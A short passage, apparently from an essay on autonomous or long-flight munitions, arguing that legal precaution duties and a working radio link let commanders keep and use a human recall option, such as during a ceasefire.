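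The opposite worry is that armies will drop a backup that earns them no credit. Their legal duties to take feasible precautions and to cancel or suspend some attacks would limit how freely they could do this. A backup can also be useful without constant attention. If a ceasefire begins in the twentieth hour, an officer who hears about it over the radio can recall the munition without having watched any of its flight, as long as the link still works.
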